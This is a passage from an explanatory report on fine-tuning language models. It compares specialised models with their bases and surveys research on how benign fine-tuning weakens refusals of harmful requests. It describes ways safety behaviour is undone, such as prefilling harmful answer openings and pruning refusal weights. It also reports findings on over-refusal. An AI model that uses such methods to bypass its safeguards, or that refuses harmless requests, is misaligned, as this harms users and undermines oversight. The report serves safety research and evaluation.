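The gain was 25.3 points on Cursor's own test but 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and only 0.7 if Kimi runs with Moonshot's software. Composer was trained with Cursor's tools, so part of its advantage is probably specific to them. The tests also differ in difficulty. CursorBench requests are short and vague, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public bug-fixing tests. The gain on Terminal-Bench suggests that Composer also learned something more general. Skill with Cursor's tools is valuable to Cursor's customers, but a company that uses other tools should expect a smaller benefit.

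Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds skill or only makes a model use its existing skill more consistently. If it only improved consistency, the model would succeed more often on its first attempt, but the share of problems it could solve in at least one of several attempts would stay flat. Cursor found that both measures rose during Composer's training, which is some evidence that Composer learned to solve problems it previously could not, at least within the number of attempts Cursor allowed.

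### Speed and cost

A company may also fine-tune a cheap model to replace an expensive one. In July 2026, Cursor listed Composer 2.5, a later version built on the same base, at 63.2 percent on an updated CursorBench and $0.55 per task. GPT-5.5 on its high setting scored 62.6 percent at $3.59 per task. Claude Fable 5 on its highest setting scored 72.9 percent but cost $18.02 per task, 33 times as much as Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports costs of $0.44 per task for Composer 2.5 and $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7.

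Kimi's base model was already inexpensive to run because it uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. Fine-tuning did not lower that cost, but it made the model good enough to replace more expensive ones on many tasks. These figures are prices, so they include any profit each supplier takes.

Training can save money more directly by teaching a model to do less unnecessary work. Cursor subtracts a penalty from the reward:

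C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x measures the model's total effort, including the tokens it writes and the tools it uses, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit of effort adds about (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for instance, it adds 1 at the start but only 0.1 once x reaches 99. The penalty for extra steps therefore rises quickly on an easy task and relatively slowly on a long one. Cursor found that this taught the model efficient habits, such as using several tools at once.

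A narrow model can be bad at other tasks and still be useful if customers have another model for them. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes," according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*.

### Thomson Reuters' legal model

Thomson Reuters has published one of the most detailed comparisons between a specialised model and its base. The company added the model, Thomson, to CoCounsel, its assistant for lawyers, in August 2026. It had first tried simpler methods, including simple LoRA fine-tuning, which made the models better at the targeted tasks but worse at others, according to Lorica, who interviewed the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron.

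In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe how Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The company's joint laboratory with Imperial College London first changed how the model answered politically contested questions, producing a model called Snowdon. Thomson Reuters then continued Snowdon's pretraining on 200 billion tokens, selected from more than 19 trillion. The mixture was about one-third company documents, one-third rewritten versions of them, and one-third general text to limit forgetting. One rewrite turned a court opinion into a lesson with questions and answers.

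This training taught the model law but damaged other abilities, so the team averaged the new weights with the old ones:

W = (1 − m) W_before + m W_after

If training moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.60 and m is 0.3, the merged weight is 0.32. The team tried many combinations of training strength and m, and found that strong training followed by a merge with a small m gave better results in law and in general ability than gentle training did. They also tried LoRA at this stage. It reduced the damage but taught the model less law, and after the remaining stages the result was no better than a model that had skipped continued pretraining. In the final recipe, the team therefore updated all the weights, then used preference tuning, with an added SFT term to stop the preferred answers from becoming less likely, and then reinforcement learning.

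All models in the comparison received the same prompts and similar settings, and could use tools only in tests that provided them. The table also includes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Thomson Reuters did not train.

| Average score | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal (10 tests) | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Tax (2 tests) | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 | 84.6 |
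| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 66.2 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 |

Thomson beat Qwen on all ten legal tests, by 1.6 points on legal research reports and 15.1 points on a set of long tasks from the legal software company Harvey. Snowdon scored slightly below Qwen on law, so the improvement came from the later training. This is good evidence that a specialised model can beat its base model when both are prompted the same way, although Thomson Reuters chose the tests and ran most of them.

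The overall average, which rose by 5.5 points across 24 tests, is less informative because just over half of the rise came from political neutrality and long documents. Snowdon had already made nearly all of the gain on long documents before the legal training began.

Evidence on fabrication is mixed. Thomson's factuality score is below Qwen's in the table, but a separate experiment in the same report implies a score of about 71.6 for Qwen, which would put Thomson ahead. On 2,700 prompts designed to elicit fabrications, unverifiable claims and similar errors, Qwen passed 94.7 percent, Snowdon 65.2 percent and Thomson 89.8 percent. Most of the decline therefore came before the legal training, and the later stages reversed much of it. The results do not suggest that legal text made the model fabricate more.

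Extra computation at answer time can provide much of the benefit of training. Chen, Parker and colleagues had Qwen write three answers to each question and combine them into one. This raised its average on four groups of tests from 65.1 to 71.2, close to the 71.9 that Thomson scored with a single answer. But it also made Qwen about four times as expensive to run on each question, whereas Thomson Reuters paid for the training once.

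In a blind study of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson to each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models, in 53 to 62 percent of comparisons. Thomson had access to the company's legal databases and the others had access to the web, so the study compared products and not just models. On legal questions, experts preferred Thomson with the databases to Thomson with only a news search, by 57 percent to 24 percent. But they were almost evenly split between Thomson with the databases and Thomson with no tools, so it is hard to tell how much the databases contributed.

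Fine-tuning can make a model worse at medicine than its base. Ordinary SFT on medical answers without reasoning did this to Olmo 3, so a clinic can't assume that a model labelled medical will give better medical answers.

Thomson's final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time, about 1 percent of what the whole effort cost. The total was about $40 million over roughly two years, including staff, legal experts, outside suppliers and earlier experiments. A company that already had clean data, good tests and an experienced team might spend far less, but few will be able to start with just the final run.

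Even after this investment, Lorica reports that Thomson handles only 5 to 10 percent of the AI processing in CoCounsel, which still uses Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models for other work. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) describes Thomson's first use as filling in tables from large collections of documents. A tuned model suits this task because it is repeated many times, so a small saving on each document adds up.

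### The cost of keeping up with new base models

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, two months before Thomson's launch. Without any training by Thomson Reuters, it came within 0.3 points of Thomson in law and beat it by 16 points in coding. A company that had waited for a better open-weight model could have had nearly the same legal score. Thomson Reuters could apply its methods to GLM-5.2 and perhaps regain the lead, but it would have to repeat the training and testing.

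The companies that train their own models retrain them regularly. Kardos-Nyheim writes that Thomson's base model has changed "many times", and C3 AI has repeated its process over five generations. *Cursor Ships Composer 2* reports that Cursor released three versions of Composer in about six months. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5 kept the same base but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

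The training examples, graders and tests remain useful when the base model changes, and Thomson Reuters expects later rounds to take less than the three months this one took. But the company has to search again for the best learning rate, which depends on the base model, and check again for skills that training may have damaged.

Whether fine-tuning pays for itself depends on how many requests the tuned model handles before a better base model arrives. If each round costs F and the tuned model saves s per request, it breaks even after F/s requests. If the clinic spends $5,000 of staff time on retraining and testing, and saves one cent per reply, it would need 500,000 replies to recover the cost, which would take almost seven years at 200 a day. A company with a million requests a day and the same saving would recover the cost of a $450,000 run in 45 days, but a $40 million programme would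 take 11 years. If it saved $3 per request, it would recover the $40 million in about two weeks.

Relying on someone else's base model also carries the risk that its terms will change. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that Alibaba wants to charge its biggest users. Hron says nothing necessarily ties Thomson Reuters to Qwen, though switching would require another round of training. Cursor is moving away from other companies' bases altogether. It announced in August 2026 that the rocket and AI company SpaceX had acquired it, and the two are training a much larger model from scratch.

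## What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety behaviour

When a clinic fine-tunes a model on its nurses' replies, it adjusts the same weights that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The training may therefore change how the model responds when someone asks which medicine would kill a relative without leaving a trace. Safety drift is any change, good or bad, that fine-tuning causes in measured safety behaviour. It can occur even when the fine-tuning is benign, meaning that the data contain nothing harmful and the developer has no harmful aim.

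### How researchers measure safety drift

Researchers give the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The requests usually come from public test sets such as SORRY-Bench, which has 440 requests on 44 topics. A judge, usually another language model, labels whether the model carried out each request. The researchers then compare the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of requests carried out, before and after fine-tuning. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when the model is only asked a single direct question.

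If training makes the model carry out n₊ requests that it used to refuse, and refuse n₋ that it used to carry out, the drift over N requests is

D = (n₊ − n₋) / N

Suppose the clinic tests both models on 400 harmful requests. The original model carries out 20 of them. The tuned model carries out 60, because training made it comply with 50 requests that the original refused and refuse 10 that the original carried out. The drift is (50 − 10)/400, or 10 percentage points.

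Some studies count refusals and others count harmful content, and the two measures can give different results. A model asked for the lethal dose of a medicine may explain why the medicine is dangerous and whom to call, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used one judge to check answers for compliance and another to check the same answers for harmful content. The rates of compliance were generally higher than the rates of harmful content.

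A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, so careful studies also test harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a parent asking how much paracetamol is too much for a toddler. Refusing these is called over-refusal. The XSTest set contains 250 harmless prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

### From one early result to 100 models

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published the first widely cited evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief on their work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024). *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2023 study as the first to show that training on a standard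 set of instructions, with no harmful examples, makes a leading model comply with more harmful requests. Later studies found the same effect in several families of open-weight models and with LoRA.

A much larger comparison found a less regular pattern than the simple loss of safety these results suggested. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models. Some were medical and legal fine-tunes already in wide use, and others were open models adapted under controlled conditions. The researchers used both general safety tests and tests written for the specialist fields. Benign fine-tuning caused large changes that differed from model to model, and a model often improved on some tests while getting worse on others.

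The two groups of models have complementary weaknesses as evidence. Widely used fine-tunes are the ones that affect patients and clients, but their developers chose different data, settings and starting models, so it is hard to say what caused a difference. In a controlled adaptation, the researcher changes one thing at a time, though perhaps in a way no company would. Khan and colleagues found instability across a collection containing both groups, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of laboratory experiments.

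They mainly criticise the practice of testing the original model and assuming that the results still hold after someone adapts it. Their findings also give reason not to rely on a single test after adaptation. If a model fine-tuned for legal work refuses more requests for malware but fewer for help with fraud, a test set made up mostly of malware requests will make it look safer.

Averaging several tests only partly solves this problem. Seth and colleagues define drift as the fall in a model's average refusal rate over seven test sets, so a 20-point rise on one test cancels a 20-point fall on another. They report over-refusal separately and warn against treating a higher average as proof of safety. For a clinic, the result on medical requests matters more than the average.

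### Three controlled cases

In a controlled experiment close to the clinic's own plan, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 medical consultations to produce a clinical assistant. The model refused 87.0 percent of HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, before training and 57.5 percent afterwards. The share it did not refuse more than tripled, although some of those answers may have been vague or useless.

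Customer service data can do even more damage. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes training open chat models with up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages about bookings, with and without customers' personal details. On SORRY-Bench, the average share of strong refusals fell from an already low 42.6 percent to below 10 percent. The damage was worst when the personal details were left in, so companies have a safety reason as well as a legal one to remove them.

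The third case varied the language of the training data. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 1,000 harmless English examples, which they checked for anything related to safety and then translated into eight other languages. They trained LoRA adapters for six models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, using one language at a time. They then tested each model on SORRY-Bench in English and in its training language. The table shows harmful compliance rates for the smallest model in each family.

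| Model | Training language | English requests, before and after | Requests in the training language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2%, 65.5% | Same test |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2%, 72.0% | 17.7%, 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2%, 76.8% | 16.6%, 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5%, 38.4% | Same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5%, 49.5% | 13.2%, 25.8% |
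| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5%, 50.5% | 23.0%, 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2%, 69.8% | Same test |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2%, 72.5% | 65.7%, 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2%, 36.5% | 42.3%, 4.8% |

Training on nearly the same content made Gemma far more compliant with harmful requests and Qwen less compliant. The Llama model trained in Hindi carried out more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi. Models with 3 or 4 billion weights generally changed less, but a company that tested them only in English could still miss a serious problem. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed on harmful English requests after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it carried out four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before.

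The amount of drift also depended on how strongly the adapter could change the model. Hawkins and colleagues repeated some runs with the scaling factor α/r at 2 instead of 8. Gemma-3-1B trained in English then reached 44.1 percent instead of 65.5, still well above its original 30.2. Changes in scores on a standard knowledge test were not a reliable sign of drift, since some models became more compliant while their scores rose and others while their scores fell.

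### One medical model, two opposite verdicts

UltraMedical is a family of Llama models that a group at Tsinghua University trained for medicine. Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether this training made the models more dangerous.

For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 high-risk medical requests on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. They phrased about 40 percent of the requests as professional or forensic questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent of the requests, and UltraMedical to 61.2 percent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave concrete harmful instructions in 1.5 percent of its answers, and UltraMedical in 47.5 percent.

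In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had models control a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication, and counted how often its responses violated medical ethics. UltraMedical models committed fewer violations than their general-purpose counterparts.

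The two studies probably tested at least one model in common. Li and colleagues name the exact model they downloaded, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, and the instruct model it was trained from. Nakao and Takemoto describe their UltraMedical models as built on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and keep the exact list in a code repository. A difference in model size or version could explain part of the disagreement, but the tests differ so much that both results could be correct for the same model.

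The starting scores partly explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6 percent of the medical questions, so its score could get much worse but barely improve. On the robot test, every Llama-family model violated medical ethics in more than 60 percent of cases. The original model's safety training seems to have prepared it to refuse a written question about poison, but not a harmful robot command. Medical training therefore had far fewer refusals to undo on the robot test.

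The required answers also differed in form, since Li and colleagues asked for ordinary text and the robot needed commands in a strict computer format. A tuned model that had become worse at producing those commands could commit fewer violations without being any more careful. Nakao and Takemoto checked for over-refusal, but they counted explicit refusals, which would not reveal failed attempts. Running both sets of requests on the same downloaded models, with one judge, would test these explanations. Until then, a clinic that wants written drafts should give more weight to Li and colleagues' results.

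Seven of the 14 medical models in the robot study were safer than their counterparts. On average, the medical models were 3.4 points safer, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tunes of similar models could differ enormously. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to their medical requests.

| Fine-tuned model | Training began from | Before | After |
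|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT (general chat) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| FuseChat-Qwen2.5-7B-SFT (general chat) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 26.9% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B (medical) | Llama-3.1-8B, a base model | 59.7% | 23.9% |

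The first two models began from the same weights and both specialise in medicine, so medical subject matter alone cannot explain the rise to 61.2 percent. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a case similar to UltraMedical, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 33 to 38 percent of harmful requests on three general test sets after LoRA training on medical questions.

Aloe, a medical model, looks safer or less safe depending on which model it is compared with. Its developers started from a base model, which had little safety behaviour to lose, and included examples of safe medical answers in the training. Aloe's rate of unsafe answers was 35.8 points lower than the base model's but 22.3 points higher than that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nakao and Takemoto also found that Aloe models did worse than their general-purpose counterparts, perhaps because those counterparts were instruct models.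 The comparison with the base model measures the effect of Aloe's training, but a clinic choosing a model would care more about the comparison with the instruct model, because it could use that model instead.

### When the judge misreads the answer

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that many measurements of drift rest on arbitrary choices. Researchers often pick a learning rate and a number of epochs without checking whether the model has learned its task, although a real developer would choose the version that does the task best. They therefore trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, selected the most accurate version of each, and tested these versions on 1,840 harmful requests from four sources. They used Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, to judge the answers.

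| Training task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science, with written reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Science, answered with one letter | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Reading, answered true or false | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

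Most of these changes are small, and Qwen3-4B appears to have become much safer on three of the four tasks. The two alarming figures come from Qwen models that had learned to answer science questions with a single letter. The researchers read the outputs and found that such models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too, and that Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe. Answering "C" to a request for bomb-making instructions is a serious fault, but it gives the user no harmful information.

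Incoherence could also make a model look safer than it is. Training on true-or-false questions also produced incoherent answers, so Qwen3-4B's fall from 27.0 to 5.2 percent may not mean that it became more cautious. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence alongside every safety score. They used perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text and is calculated as e raised to the power of another language model's average loss per token on the text.

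Safety measurements can conflict even when a model's answers are coherent. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model to requests from SORRY-Bench but more to those from BeaverTails-Intent. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, the two judges' results moved in opposite directions between the first and fifth epochs, with the share of harmful answers falling and the compliance rate rising.

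Harmfulness generally increased in the first epoch or two of fine-tuning and then declined, for reasons that remain unclear. Hawkins and colleagues concentrated on models trained for one epoch because the effects were strongest there, so a developer who keeps training until accuracy peaks may see less drift than they did.

Whether a judge's mistakes distort the measured drift depends on whether fine-tuning changes how often it makes them. Suppose a share t of the answers is truly harmful, and the judge catches a share s of those but also flags a share f of the safe ones. The measured rate is then

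m = s·t + f·(1 − t)

Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers are harmful (t), and the judge flags 90 percent of harmful answers (s) and 2 percent of safe ones (f). The measured rate of harm is then 6.4 percent. If training leaves t unchanged but gives the model an odd style that causes the judge to flag 10 percent of its safe answers, the measured rate rises to 14 percent, an apparent drift of 7.6 points with no increase in harm. If s and f stay the same and t changes, the measured drift is (s − f) times the true drift, so an imperfect judge understates it.

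Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They tested it on 291 harmful requests in each language and checked a judge's results against human readers. The judge flagged 5.2 percent of the Korean answers before training and 17.9 percent afterwards, but the researchers detected no change in English. When they repeated the training without Korean examples, the judge still flagged about 18 percent of the Korean answers.

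Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the training runs without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, about 40 to 75 percent of the 14.1-point rise the judge had measured for that run. The judge also flagged answers to harmless Korean prompts 5.5 points more often for the tuned model, which suggests that it was reacting partly to a change in style.

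A fourth reader, one of the researchers, did not detect a rise in unsafe answers. In a sample of 94 requests, that reader marked one answer unsafe before training and five afterwards, each on a different request. If training had no effect, chance alone would split six such answers at least this unevenly 22 percent of the time, so a sample of this size can easily miss a moderate change. On a second model, IBM's Granite, two of the four readers detected a rise.

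Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested whether the drift was just a sign of failed training. Their first run had made the model slightly worse at following instructions, so they trained it again to summarise news in one sentence. Its summaries came closer to the reference versions, but the share of flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points. The model also got worse at following general instructions again, so this run does not fully separate safety drift from wider damage.

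These objections weaken the evidence for small changes much more than for large ones. If human reviewers confirmed only 40 percent of the 42.6-point rise that Hawkins and colleagues measured for Gemma-3-1B in Portuguese, 17 points would remain. Li and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 91 percent of 200 answers, so ordinary judging errors are unlikely to explain a rise of almost 60 points. A drift of 3 or 4 points, measured with one judge and one set of requests, is much weaker evidence, especially if the tuned model gives very short answers.

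### Changes that refusal tests miss

A lower harmful compliance rate is not always an improvement. After training, Qwen3-0.6B also complied less with ordinary requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was breaking down. A lower rate can also leave users worse off, for example when a patient asks about a safe dose and gets no useful answer.

Over-refusal may not appear until someone changes the prompt. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to act responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with the highest violation rates. MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, refused 7.0 percent of harmless instructions without the reminder and 96.3 percent with it. The clinic should therefore test the tuned model with the exact prompt it plans to use, and retest it whenever that prompt changes.

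Fine-tuning can also affect bias and truthfulness. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on programming examples improved a model's Python but also raised its score on a test of stereotypes. Training on medical questions raised its medical score but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, with every standard method the researchers used to choose the examples. With some of those methods, the model also did worse on BBQ, another test of bias. In another experiment, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were monitoring. Paramkusham's small models became less truthful after some kinds of specialist training and more truthful after others.

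Privacy is harder to test because the same fact can be proper to share in one setting and improper in another. A clinic's assistant may mention a patient's pregnancy in a draft to her midwife but not in a letter to her employer. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) report that benign fine-tuning can break a model's ability to make such distinctions. They found that the models' internal features related to privacy were unusually fragile, while those needed for the task survived. Testing a model with requests for weapons or malware would not detect this damage, because it appears in responses to ordinary requests, such as one to write to an employer.

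Clinical quality can fall along with safety. Li and colleagues scored answers for "safe helpfulness", which requires a model to leave out harmful details and still give sound medical guidance, such as advice to call a poison centre. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 out of 100 and UltraMedical scored 48.1.

Some clinical errors involve no harmful request, such as the wrong answers to medical questions that Olmo 3 gave more often after ordinary SFT. If the clinic's tuned model tells the patient who missed two tablets to take three at once, no refusal test will detect the error, because her question was reasonable and the model answered it. To catch such errors, the clinic needs to test both the original model and the tuned one on a set of ordinary patient questions, with answers its own nurses have checked.

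## Why training on harmless data can weaken safety training

Training a model on thousands of harmless replies, such as a nurse's answers about blood-pressure tablets, can make it more likely to help a poisoner. Researchers have proposed explanations involving the opening words of an answer, the weights that refusals share with other abilities, the path that training takes, the data, and settings such as the learning rate. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others, and several may be true at once.

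### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer and leaves those of later tokens much as they were after pretraining. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Suppose someone asks the clinic's model which medicine would kill a relative without leaving a trace. The table shows an invented probability for each token of the refusal "I cannot help with that", given the tokens before it.

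| Token | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| cannot | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| help | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| with | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| that | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the chance of the whole refusal, which rises about 600-fold, from 0.0008 to 0.46. The words "I cannot" account for a factor of 475 and the other three words for a factor of 1.3. After "I cannot", even a model without safety training will usually finish the sentence as a refusal, because such sentences continue that way in ordinary text. But if the answer begins with "The", little prevents the next words from naming a medicine. The nurses' replies begin directly with advice. If training on them cut the probability of "I" from 0.98 to 0.5, half of the answers would start some other way.

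If this explanation is right, changing only the opening words of a model's answer should make the model much safer or much more dangerous. Qi and colleagues tested this on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of them, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat version refused almost every request, but when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced a harmful continuation in 42.1 percent of cases.

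Harmless training data can disturb these openings indirectly. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas examples in downstream datasets often go straight to the answer. The loss on the first tokens is therefore high, which produces large gradient steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that these steps also disturb the openings of refusals. Consistent with this, when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5 to 22.1 percent in the first 10 steps, and reached only 25.5 percent after more than 600.

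However, training on harmless data does not always weaken shallow refusals. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began 96.7 percent of its answers to the harmful requests with "I am unable", but training on the same conversations raised its harmful compliance rate only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. The researchers trained Gemma at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama.

The researchers also tried penalising changes to the first five tokens during training. They combined this penalty with a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over the first 10 steps. On the summarising task, the combination held Llama's harmful compliance rate to 3.2 percent, compared with 23.4 percent after ordinary training. But the rate was 3.8 percent with the warm-up alone and 23.1 percent with the penalty alone. The penalty did work on its own on a database task, so the experiment only partly supports the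 explanation.

In a more persuasive test, the researchers first trained Llama to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. After it was then trained on summarisation, it complied with 2.1 percent of harmful requests. But the extra training used 256 safety examples, so some of the benefit may have come from the amount of safety training rather than its depth.

How shallow safety training is also seems to depend on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents training examples in stages. The staged version suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

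### Whether the ability to refuse survives

A model that complies with a harmful request may still contain much of what it needs to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful from harmless text increasingly well as an answer gets longer, so this state can indicate that a text is harmful while the model continues to write it. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn.

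Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for a similar signal after benign fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it carried out none of the HEx-PHI requests. After further training on 100 examples from Alpaca, a common set of general instructions, it carried out 59.6 percent of them. They then examined which words the model's internal state favoured at each layer. Support for refusal words still grew through the layers, but support for compliant words grew earlier and ended up higher. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to zero.

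Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 percent of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones. But after the final layer, the model only converts that state into token probabilities, so copying it was almost certain to work. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" reduced harmful compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 percent, but Qi and colleagues had shown that such openings also work on base models, so the reduction could come from pretraining rather than from safety training that survived fine-tuning.

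The repair with ten examples is more convincing, although a fair comparison would also train a model that had never had safety training on the same ten. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It reports that fine-tuning leaves the shape of the loss on harmful content largely intact, which suggests that safety behaviour has moved to less influential weights rather than disappeared.

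### Whether safety has its own weights

If refusals depend on a small, separate set of weights, removing those weights should stop the refusals without harming other abilities, and freezing them should protect the refusals during fine-tuning. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested both predictions on Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They scored each weight's importance to refusals and to ordinary tasks, then selected those that mattered only for refusals.

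These weights made up about 3 percent of the total. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse from 0 to more than 90 percent, with little effect on other abilities. However, freezing them during fine-tuning protected the models only against minor changes. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can create new routes around the original safety mechanism. Refusals may depend on these weights without being stored only in them.

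In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate safety component in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. They subtracted each base model's weights from its aligned version's weights and took the main directions of the difference. Earlier work had treated this "subspace" as the location of safety. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics, harmful answers and a mixture of the two.

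The changes from harmful training were no more concentrated in the supposed safety directions than those from mathematics training. In both cases, changes along these directions had unusually strong effects, improving mathematical performance and increasing harmfulness. In a Qwen model with about 1.5 billion weights, training on the mixture raised mathematical accuracy from 47 to 60 percent and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers removed the part of the change in the safety directions, both effects shrank together.

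They also compared the main directions of different kinds of training. The greatest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics or, in models that had been through separate safety tuning, between safety tuning and mathematics. If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should have overlapped most, because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. The overlap with mathematics offers a simple explanation for drift, which is that learning a harmless task moves the model along directions that refusals also use.

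The two studies can be reconciled because they examined different things. Wei and colleagues selected individual weights by their effect on particular answers and excluded any that were important for ordinary tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues studied the broad directions in which training moves a model, and tested only linear subspaces. A model could have a few weights used only for refusals, while the rest of its safety behaviour relies on weights shared with ordinary tasks. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* finds that three common methods of safety training change the feed-forward weights only minimally, so later training may not have to change them much to undo the effect.

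*AsFT* reports that changes along the direction in which alignment moved the weights preserve safety, while changes at right angles to that direction quickly make the model less safe. Avoiding the alignment direction during fine-tuning would therefore not protect a model either.

### How training can bend towards sensitive weights

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that harmless training can weaken safety even if very few of the directions in which a model's weights can move matter for it. If 1,000 directions out of 8 billion were sensitive, a random update would have only about one eight-millionth of its squared length in them. But the slope of the loss changes as the weights move, so even if the first update avoids the sensitive directions, later updates can turn towards them.

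A loss with two weights is enough to show this. Let u be a weight that matters for the new task and s one that matters for refusals, with s = 0 the safe value. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is

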